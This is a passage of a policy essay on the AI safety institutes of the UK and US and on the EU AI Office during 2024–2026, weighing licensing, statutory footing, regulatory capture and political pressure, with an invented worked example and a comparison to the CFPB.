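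Staffing is a more practical objection to licensing. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that AI regulation could cost more because of the skills and computing power it needs. The UK institute's annual budget is about £66 million, which pays for research. To match those regulators, it would need at least half as much money again, even if all its researchers moved to licensing. ControlAI doesn't estimate how much money or how many staff licensing would need. Automatic approval would reduce the work on application licences, but someone would still have to decide which applications added a significant capability.

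The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that fees or levies on industry might cover the cost, as they do in finance and pharmaceuticals. That money would not immediately bring in enough specialists, because there are few of them and they can earn far more working for the companies they would license.

Dependence on developers can also lead to regulatory capture. To keep its access, a voluntary institute might soften a report or stay silent about a refusal. Hiring from developers could have a similar effect. A New York Times report carried by Malaysia's *The Star* describes the institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. People with that experience know how the systems work, but may also accept a former employer's view of which risks are serious. The House of Lords committee report *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (February 2024) recommended stronger governance and transparency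 at the institute to guard against capture.

The government's conduct gives some grounds for concern about industry capture. Ministers declined to name companies that had refused access in 2024, and the Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic in 2026, though ordinary commercial confidentiality could explain both. The institute has also published findings that embarrassed its main suppliers, including its report on Mythos 5, which a captured body would be unlikely to do.

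Legal powers would remove only part of the institute's dependence on developers. A licensing regulator could demand access to a model, but it would still need the developer's engineers to explain how the model worked, and it would still recruit from the same companies. Companies would also have more reason to capture it, because a lenient licensing decision is worth much more to them than a lenient research report. A power to demand access carries less risk of capture, because the institute would no longer need developers' permission but would have no licences to grant.

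### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how these considerations trade off. Suppose the value of testing is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the chance that the institute gets access, the quality of what the developer shares, and the chance that a finding changes the release.

Suppose that under voluntary testing, the institute gets 80% of the models it wants, developers share 90% of the useful information, and 40% of serious findings change a release. Suppose also that compulsory testing raises access to 100% and the share of serious findings that change a release to 80%, but developers share only 60% of the useful information because they are more guarded with a body that can punish them.

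| Invented case | Access | Quality of sharing | Chance of changing the release | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Compulsory testing with enforcement | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Voluntary testing, more responsive developers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Compulsory access without enforcement | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

With the initial figures, compulsory testing does much better than voluntary testing. The two are equal if voluntary findings change releases about 67% of the time (0.48 ÷ 0.72), and voluntary testing is slightly better at 70%. Someone who believes that developers nearly always act on serious findings can therefore reasonably oppose enforcement powers, and someone who believes they do so less than half the time can reasonably support them.

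The last row shows that the case for giving an institute only the power to demand access depends heavily on how companies would react. If they became as guarded as they would under a power to fine them, but could still ignore the results, the access power would do worse than voluntary testing. If they stayed as open as before, its value would be 0.36, compared with 0.29 for ordinary voluntary testing.

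The formula also treats every model as equally important, but a company may be most likely to withhold the model it expects to do worst. In that case, an institute with access to 80% of models would miss more than 20% of the danger, and compulsory access would be worth more than the table indicates.

Nobody has published a proper measurement of any of the three quantities, though access comes closest. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that in August 2026 Narayan claimed access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. But the count of models doesn't separate tests done before release from those done after, and neither figure shows how many requests developers refused. When a member of Parliament asked about particular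 companies, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has received, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The quality of sharing is harder to measure because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, there has been no common framework for describing the kinds and levels of access evaluators get. The framework they propose could eventually allow comparisons between companies or countries.

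The public has examples of developers fixing problems that an institute found, but doesn't know how often findings change a release. In 2024, Clark's committee requested a list of changes that developers had made or declined, which would show this. The government could publish yearly totals without revealing commercial secrets: how many models the institute requested before release, how many it received in time, how many serious problems it reported, and how many of those the developer fixed before launch.

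## Does staying out of regulation protect an institute from politics?

Politicians may have less reason to fight over an institute that cannot fine companies or block their products. Araujo, Fort and Guest made this argument in 2024, before either the UK or the US institute had worked under a government sceptical of its purpose. Both institutes still test models. But the US institute has since lost two directors and can no longer publish freely, and the White House has made the most important decisions about American models largely without it. The UK institute kept its ministers' support but later lost access to some new models after a request from Washington.

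### The US institute under two presidents

The Biden administration announced the US institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order that placed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes, but he kept the institute. The institute, which had no regulatory powers, outlasted the compulsory requirements, which supports the claim that an institute is safer without powers. However, Trump could revoke the requirements on his own only because they came from an executive order rather than an act of Congress.

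In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The complaint had some basis, even though the institute had no regulatory powers. The Associated Press reports that, under Biden, the leading companies had agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. A sceptic could see that as regulation in practice, and staying out of regulation protects an institute only if politicians believe it has done so.

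Much of the institute's work continued after it was renamed. It still tested models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The administration disliked AI safety as a cause but still wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and in July 2025 its AI Action Plan directed the institute to lead assessments related to national security.

The administration intervened more directly in April 2026, when the White House forced out the institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

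The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk for refusing to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. The institute had no part in that dispute, and its lack of regulatory powers did not keep its director out of it. This could easily happen again, because few people understand frontier models well enough to run such a body, and many of them have worked for one of the companies that build them.

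Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head.

Between the two departures, the institute became less visible to the public. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, Transformer reports. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why. In November the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the institute.

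The halt to publication probably hurt the US institute more than it would have hurt a regulator, which could still order a company to fix a model. The institute can only persuade, and it now has to do so in private. Researchers, customers and members of Congress cannot cite a report they have never seen, and a company can ignore it without embarrassment.

The institute's second change of name had nothing to do with its work. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permitted, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The next day NIST revised its general AI web page, first published in 2017, which is now titled *Super intelligence*. Soon afterwards the institute took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

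### Who made the main American decisions of 2026

In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls barred the company from releasing them to any foreign national (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*), and Anthropic withdrew both. Nearly three weeks later Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the restrictions, saying the company had addressed the government's concerns.

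The institute had the relevant expertise. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with the company. But the tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

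The institute's lack of legal powers may not fully explain its loss of influence. The Commerce Department had the legal authority to impose and lift the controls, yet Lutnick appears to have had less say than several people who were closer to the President. A legal power would probably have got the institute into the meetings, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone there followed its advice.

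Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed, and cites a source who said that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

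By then Trump had given security agencies the leading role in testing. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, opens with a promise not to hold back innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). According to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three bodies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks.

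The agencies set a secret threshold for cyber ability, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the company releases the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Those partners get the model before other customers so they can strengthen their defences.

A May draft of the order would have allowed the government 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted. The institute is part of his department, so this gives it an indirect way to contribute.

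The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the concentration of authority in the NSA. The agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation, a research organisation that advises on science policy, wants independent research centres under government contract to check the assessments. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

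Keeping the institute out of regulation therefore did not stop officials from intervening in companies' release decisions. They did so through bodies that are more secretive than the institute was before June. Some secrecy is reasonable when a test shows how to attack real networks. But a company that disagrees with a classified finding, or a citizen who thinks it too lenient, has little information with which to challenge it.

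The voluntary framework followed in August. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that officials met technology companies on 4 August to finalise it, and that it applies only to closed models, whose developers keep tight control of them. The White House had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), so outsiders could not tell what role, if any, it gave the institute. Transformer had earlier described reports that the role would be "crucial".

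NDTV notes that the institute was also missing from the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department was on the list. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that the administration had since begun using the programme to decide which organisations could have Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

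On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office. Eastern Eye's account of the membership doesn't mention anyone from the institute.

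The force reports to Trump and Wiles. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. If it recommends a larger role for the institute, the past year will look like a transition. In November, however, the institute's staff still had no permanent director, and former officials said a White House office had asked them to report to it informally.

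### The UK institute's new name and narrower remit

The UK institute changed its name on 14 February 2025, four months before its American counterpart. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons science committee that "security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would address through other programmes.

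Kyle also expanded the institute's work by creating a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, and by telling the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The institute kept its interest in models that might escape human control. Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

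The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to the safety institute's closer ties with defence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear models for military use before they were ready. She wanted safety evaluations to be independent of partnerships with industry. The safety institute later reported flaws in every leading model it tested, which doesn't suggest that it became lenient, though little of its defence work is public.

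Dropping bias and free speech may have protected the institute, because they are among the most politically contested subjects in AI. The decision also shows how little the institute controls its own remit. Kyle narrowed it with an announcement, and a successor could widen it or narrow it further without asking Parliament.

### The dispute over access in September 2026

For most of 2026 the institute received leading American models early. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of very few organisations to have received Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Westminster Brief. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. In a letter that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, The Indian Express reports.

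On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The claim may be true if American agencies had already reviewed the models the institute received earlier in the year, but British officials had not publicly described such a condition.

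The timing was awkward for Britain because Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York two days earlier, on a trip during which he proposed that the institute take a leading role in AI safety internationally. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". The British government played down the dispute and said the institute continued to work closely with companies and the American government.

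On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute lacked access for 17 days, which seems to be the time between Politico's report and the first report that the White House had relented. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released it more than three weeks before Politico's report.

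Narayan credited "the conversations we've had" with restoring access. Britain therefore regained access through friendly relations with Washington, which no British law could have achieved. But neither those relations nor the institute's neutrality had prevented the loss of access. The White House's stated concern was that American agencies should test American models and secure American systems first. It did not accuse the institute of bias or of trying to regulate American companies.

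### Could a British access power have overcome the objection?

If Parliament had already made access before release a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, how much the law helped would have depended on what the American government did.

The law would probably have helped if the White House had made only a request, as it reportedly did in September. An American company could have told the White House that a legal duty abroad left it no choice. At present, a company that shares a model with the institute against the White House's wishes does so voluntarily, so it is much easier to blame.

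A British law requiring access to models could conflict with a binding American order. The June export controls prohibited Anthropic from releasing its models to foreign nationals, which would presumably include most of the institute's testers. A company can obey both laws by staying out of the British market. That would keep an untested model from British customers, but the institute would learn nothing about it, and a criminal or a foreign state could still use it against British networks from elsewhere.

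The White House could also turn a request into an order if a British law was defeating the request. It has shown it is willing to use export controls on AI models. Parliament could try to deter this by imposing large penalties on companies that refuse access, but those companies don't control American export policy.

Some alternatives depend less on the developers. The British and American institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, so the American institute could share test results even for models it cannot share. This is less reassuring because the White House has stopped the American institute from publishing. The UK institute can also test open models without anyone's permission, but its work would then lag months behind the closed models.

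The EU's experience does not yet settle the question. The Commission has had the power to demand access since August 2026, but it has not announced an evaluation of any model, and there has been no public dispute in which the US government told a company to refuse. If that happens, the Commission can back its demand with access to a larger market than Britain's.

An access power would therefore help Britain resist informal pressure, but it would help much less against a determined American government. The September dispute is a reasonable argument for such a power. Ministers would be promising too much, though, if they said the power guaranteed access to American models.

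### The British promise of a statutory footing

After the 2024 election, Labour ministers planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In January 2025 they told MPs that this would strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Their answers to Parliament became steadily less specific over the rest of the year.

On 31 March 2025, Feryal Clark, a technology minister, answered a question about giving the institute regulatory powers. She said the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems and would launch a public consultation in due course, according to Parallel Parliament. She also promised to support and grow the institute, but did not say whether the legislation would cover it.

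An MP asked in July whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark replied on 18 July that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). This time she did not mention legislation, a consultation or the institute. Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords much the same answer that October. When an MP asked about compulsory safety assessments in April 2026, Narayan described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament).

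Ministers hadn't publicly withdrawn the promise of a statutory footing, and none of these questions asked about it directly, so the answers don't prove that they had abandoned it. Clark could have thought it a separate matter. But no minister was publicly acting on the promise, and a government that still intended to introduce a bill within months would probably have said so when MPs gave it the chance.

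### The US AI Security and Innovation Act

The US House Science Committee considered and amended the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June 2026. According to Transformer, the bill would write the US institute's role into law so that an administration could not easily close it. The institute's current duties, which include managing the voluntary agreements and testing foreign models, are not written into law.

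The bill would authorise $20 million for the institute. That is twice its regular allocation of $10 million, but only a third more than the roughly $15 million it has for 2026, counting half of its loan. The institute would still have about a quarter of the UK institute's annual budget. Lawmakers wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act, but a procedural rule capped it at the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Even the $20 million would not be guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to provide the money separately.

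The bill also calls for a study of whether the institute should move from NIST to another office in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. The study would also consider whether the institute needs more powers and funding. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth, which may conflict with safety.

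Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects modest results from the bill. He told Transformer that its money could let the safety institute do something similar to its current work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A secure legal position might also help it recruit people who would hesitate to join a body that a president could close.

### What a statute could have prevented

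Establishing the two institutes in law would not, by itself, have changed much of what happened to them. NIST has its own statute, and that did not protect the institute inside it. More specific statutory provisions might have helped.

| Event | Effect of a law that only established the institute | Provision that might have helped more |
|---|---|---|
| The US institute's second change of name | Might have prevented it, since Trump's order applied only where the law permitted | An official name in the statute |
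| The removal of Burns | Little or none | A fixed term for the director and limited grounds for removal |
| The halt to publication | None | A duty to publish findings, with exceptions for security and trade secrets |
| Decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6 made elsewhere | Little or none | A duty on other agencies to consult the institute and record its advice |
| The UK institute's loss of access | None | A legal right to test models, within the limits of British law abroad |

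Only the last provision would give an institute power over developers. The others restrict what ministers and presidents can do to it, so a legislature could adopt them for a purely technical body.

Legal protections for an institute would have drawbacks. A fixed term makes a director harder to remove for incompetence as well as for political reasons, and a duty to publish could make companies more careful about what they share. Governments can also get around a statute by cutting the institute's budget, leaving a post empty or not asking for advice, as has happened to some regulators. Still, a president usually has to break or repeal a law in public, whereas nobody outside the administration knows who ended the US institute's reports or why.

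### Why both institutes survived

Neither institute had a statute to protect it, and both outlasted the governments that created them. The UK institute began under a Conservative government, continued under Labour after the 2024 election, and received new funding under Burnham. In January 2026 a minister called it "world leading" in the House of Lords and noted its new role coordinating the international network, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

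The US institute's survival is more surprising, since Trump had cancelled so much of Biden's AI policy. In May 2026 its agreements expanded to cover every major American frontier developer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the expansion as part of a sharp change in an administration that had put rapid innovation first. As models became more dangerous, officials needed people who could test them, and the institute already had testers on staff.

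The institute's lack of powers probably helped it reach that point. Neither the administration nor the industry had much to gain from closing it, because doing so would have saved very little money and relieved companies of no legal duty. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. The company might have been less willing to support a larger budget for an agency that could fine it, although some developers have since called for binding rules.

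But neither institute had regulatory powers, and they fared very differently. The British one gained money and influence, while the American one lost two directors and stopped publishing. Each government's attitude explains this better than the institutes' design does. Successive British governments wanted a prominent institute, partly because it gave the country influence over a technology that American companies dominate. The Trump administration wanted the tests but preferred to make the decisions in the White House.

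The British record is therefore only partly reassuring, because the institute has not yet worked under a prime minister who wanted to keep its findings quiet.

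## Does regulatory power expose an institute to political pressure?

A developer that dislikes one of the UK institute's findings can ignore it. If the European Commission threatens to fine the developer or take its model off the market, the developer has a much stronger reason to lobby officials, seek help from its own government or campaign to change the law. Pressure over the EU's rules for advanced models began more than a year before the Commission could enforce them.

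### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice was an obvious target for lobbying because it turns the AI Act's broad duties into specific procedures. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl studied the process through interviews and lobbying papers, and concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the groups said had privileged access.

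Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta, in a confidential paper from early 2025, called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Later that year Meta refused to sign the finished Code. It must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, whereas a company that refuses to work with the UK institute has no such obligation.

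More complaints followed as the drafting ended. In June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They said consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. At the end of the month, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage.

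It isn't surprising that the campaign groups found corporate influence, since they exist to expose it. Drafters also need to talk to the companies that will follow the Code, because those companies know which procedures are practical. Companies' access to drafters doesn't by itself show that lobbying made the Code worse. Stronger evidence would be that drafters dropped a useful requirement after a company objected, without a good technical reason. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the final version still required more than at least one large company was willing to accept.

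### Objections from Washington

Euronews reports that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. It did so even though the Code was voluntary and the AI Office could not yet fine anyone.

President Trump firmly opposes regulation of the industry, and earlier European investigations had already angered his administration, according to an October 2026 AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Such opposition can affect decisions without an explicit threat. A New York Times report based on more than 20 interviews found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to increase regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow (summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

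The American government can also make it harder for the EU to examine a model. After the US export controls of June 2026, the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted anonymously that the same thing could happen again, The New Indian Express reports. The UK institute had received Mythos before its launch, but this is weak evidence that developers are readier to share models with a body that cannot punish them, because the Commission had no power to demand access until August and Britain has unusually close security ties with the United States. The UK institute also lost access to new models in September, so its lack of powers did not protect it from the American government.

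So far, American opposition has not stopped the Commission from investigating American companies. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised in the autumn to keep enforcing the rules, and in November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents. It has also taken a broad view of its authority. A spokesman told AFP that the Act applies from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market. If the Commission had wanted an excuse to avoid a dispute with Washington, it could have said that the Act exempts research.

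### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Businesses campaigned to delay the AI Act, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament passed the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have applied.

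Most of the delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as policing and the courts, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. The changes most relevant to the AI Office come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text.

| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
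| High-risk systems for listed uses | Postponed the main duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed the main duties to 2 August 2028, a year after the Act's last original deadline |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Gave systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | No change |
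| Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers | No change |
| Codes of practice | Ended the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act; it now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate |
| AI Office's powers over finished AI systems | Extended considerably |

The campaign for delay therefore won extra time for many businesses that make or use high-risk systems, but not for developers of frontier models. The Commission's power to fine those developers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned.

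Political pressure may not fully explain the delay either. The European Union gave practical reasons in the regulation's preamble, saying that the technical standards were late and that member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time. Fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act's implementation, according to the New York Times report. The two explanations can both be true, since the missing standards gave legislators a respectable reason to grant what businesses wanted.

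The extended powers cover finished applications. The Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, because it runs on OpenAI's models and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this larger enforcement role among eight changes for companies to prioritise.

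When it investigates such a system, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. It must get a judge's permission for an inspection if national law requires that permission. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

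Making the Office the only supervisor has mixed effects on political pressure. Washington might find it easier to intimidate the regulator of one small member state than the Commission. But a company that persuades the Commission to leave it alone no longer has to worry about 27 national authorities. The Omnibus partly guards against this by letting a national authority that suspects a breach ask the Office to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* also lets national authorities request action on general-purpose models, but sets no deadline for a reply.

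The Omnibus also requires the Office to have "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the usual budget process. Politicians can therefore easily weaken enforcement without changing the Office's powers, by declining to pay for enough staff. In the autumn of 2026, the Office had around 125 employees, about 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP that this was nowhere near enough.

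### The Commission's other jobs

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements for the EU. Suppose the Office's staff recommend withdrawing an American model, and the US government threatens to raise tariffs on European cars. The same commissioners would have to decide on the withdrawal and respond to the tariffs. They might keep a dangerous model on the market to protect an unrelated industry. A separate agency would not have to make that trade-off, although politicians could still pressure it through its budget and appointments.

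A similar conflict exists within AI policy. Von der Leyen has proposed talks with the main frontier developers about pacing the technology's growth. The Commission is also reportedly preparing formal proceedings against two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could give her leverage in the talks, or she might be tempted to be lenient with the companies to reach an agreement. If the Commission dropped a case, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was the evidence or the talks.

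The Office must also promote AI, as it has since it opened with units for research and innovation. The Omnibus allows it to set up an EU-wide regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies develop and test new systems before selling them. Such programmes are meant partly to help companies reach the market faster, and the Office would also police the systems in this one. Uuk notes that the Office reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work when it briefed the AI Act's advisory forum on 16 November. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s over a similar combination of duties.

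The Office may be more reluctant to restrict a French model than an American one, because it is supposed to help European AI companies. That role would also make it easier for Washington to dismiss even a fair decision against an American developer as protectionism. The sandbox is unlikely to make the Office lenient towards OpenAI or Google, because smaller companies get priority.

Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the Office both "political backing" and "operational independence". The Office probably needs both, but they can conflict. It would need commissioners to defend it in a dispute with the US government, and commissioners who will face the political consequences of a decision will want a say in it.

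### The case for political control

There is a good argument for leaving the final decision to politicians. A test can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but not how much disruption Europe should accept to prevent one. Withdrawing a widely used model might interrupt work in hospitals and thousands of businesses. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission if it handles such a decision badly, but neither voters nor their representatives choose the Office's testers.

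Political control can also lead to stricter enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Two other members signed an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, by following up information requests with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. An independent office would have less reason to listen to demands for either stricter or more lenient enforcement.

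The Court of Justice also protects companies, because it can cancel or reduce a fine. In cases about AI systems, the Office must publish its decisions, even when it closes a case without finding a breach. But the Court is far more useful against harsh decisions than against inaction. If the Commission never opens a case, it has no decision to publish and a company's critics have nothing to appeal. Courts are therefore least able to correct pressure from industry and the US government, which mostly want less enforcement.

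### The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Unlike the US AI institute, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a founding statute, enforcement powers, and funding that does not depend on Congress's annual budget. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis, and it can take action against banks and lenders. The Federal Reserve must give it the amount its director considers reasonably necessary, up to a legal limit. Even so, its enforcement powers and strong statute did not protect it from a hostile administration after President Trump returned to office in 2025.

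The administration soon tried to shrink the CFPB, and a court blocked mass dismissals in March 2025. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld that order in June 2026 and stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a narrower result, in which the court refused to immediately approve a plan to lay off about half of the remaining staff and left a lower court to review it first. In both accounts, the staff kept their jobs for the time being.

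In November 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel decided that the statute allowed the bureau to draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits. The Federal Reserve was making a loss by that calculation, so the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request any more money. Three federal judges have since rejected this reading, as Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* explains. The third, Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled in September 2026 that Vought has a duty to request the money the bureau needs, in a case brought by twenty-two states and the District of Columbia. She also held that his refusal violated the constitutional separation of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

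These victories kept the bureau open but didn't restore its work. Its enforcement remained curtailed as of 10 November 2026, a week after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the bureau could regain its former stature in January 2029, when the next president takes office. On 12 November, Perera's *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026) reported that the bureau was asking a judge to uphold its decision to weaken its rules against discrimination in lending.

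The statute therefore protected the bureau's existence much better than its purpose. A court can stop a director from dismissing staff or refusing money, but it can't easily make an unwilling director pursue banks vigorously. Still, the statute gave the bureau's union, state governments and advocacy groups grounds to sue. When the Trump administration stopped the US AI institute from publishing its assessments, outsiders had no comparable law to sue under.

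The comparison applies better to a future American AI regulator than to the EU AI Office. A president can replace the bureau's head and reverse its policy within weeks. The Commission has 27 members nominated by different governments, so a single election cannot turn it against its own regulations that quickly.

An AI regulator that stopped enforcing the law might also be harder to replace than the bureau. Private lawyers in the United States are organising to bring cases that the bureau has abandoned. A borrower who has paid an illegal fee can often find the evidence in their own records, but nobody can find a hidden danger in an unreleased model that way. The EU has also shelved a planned law that would have made it easier for claimants to hold AI companies liable for harm.

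### Enforcement decisions and scientific findings

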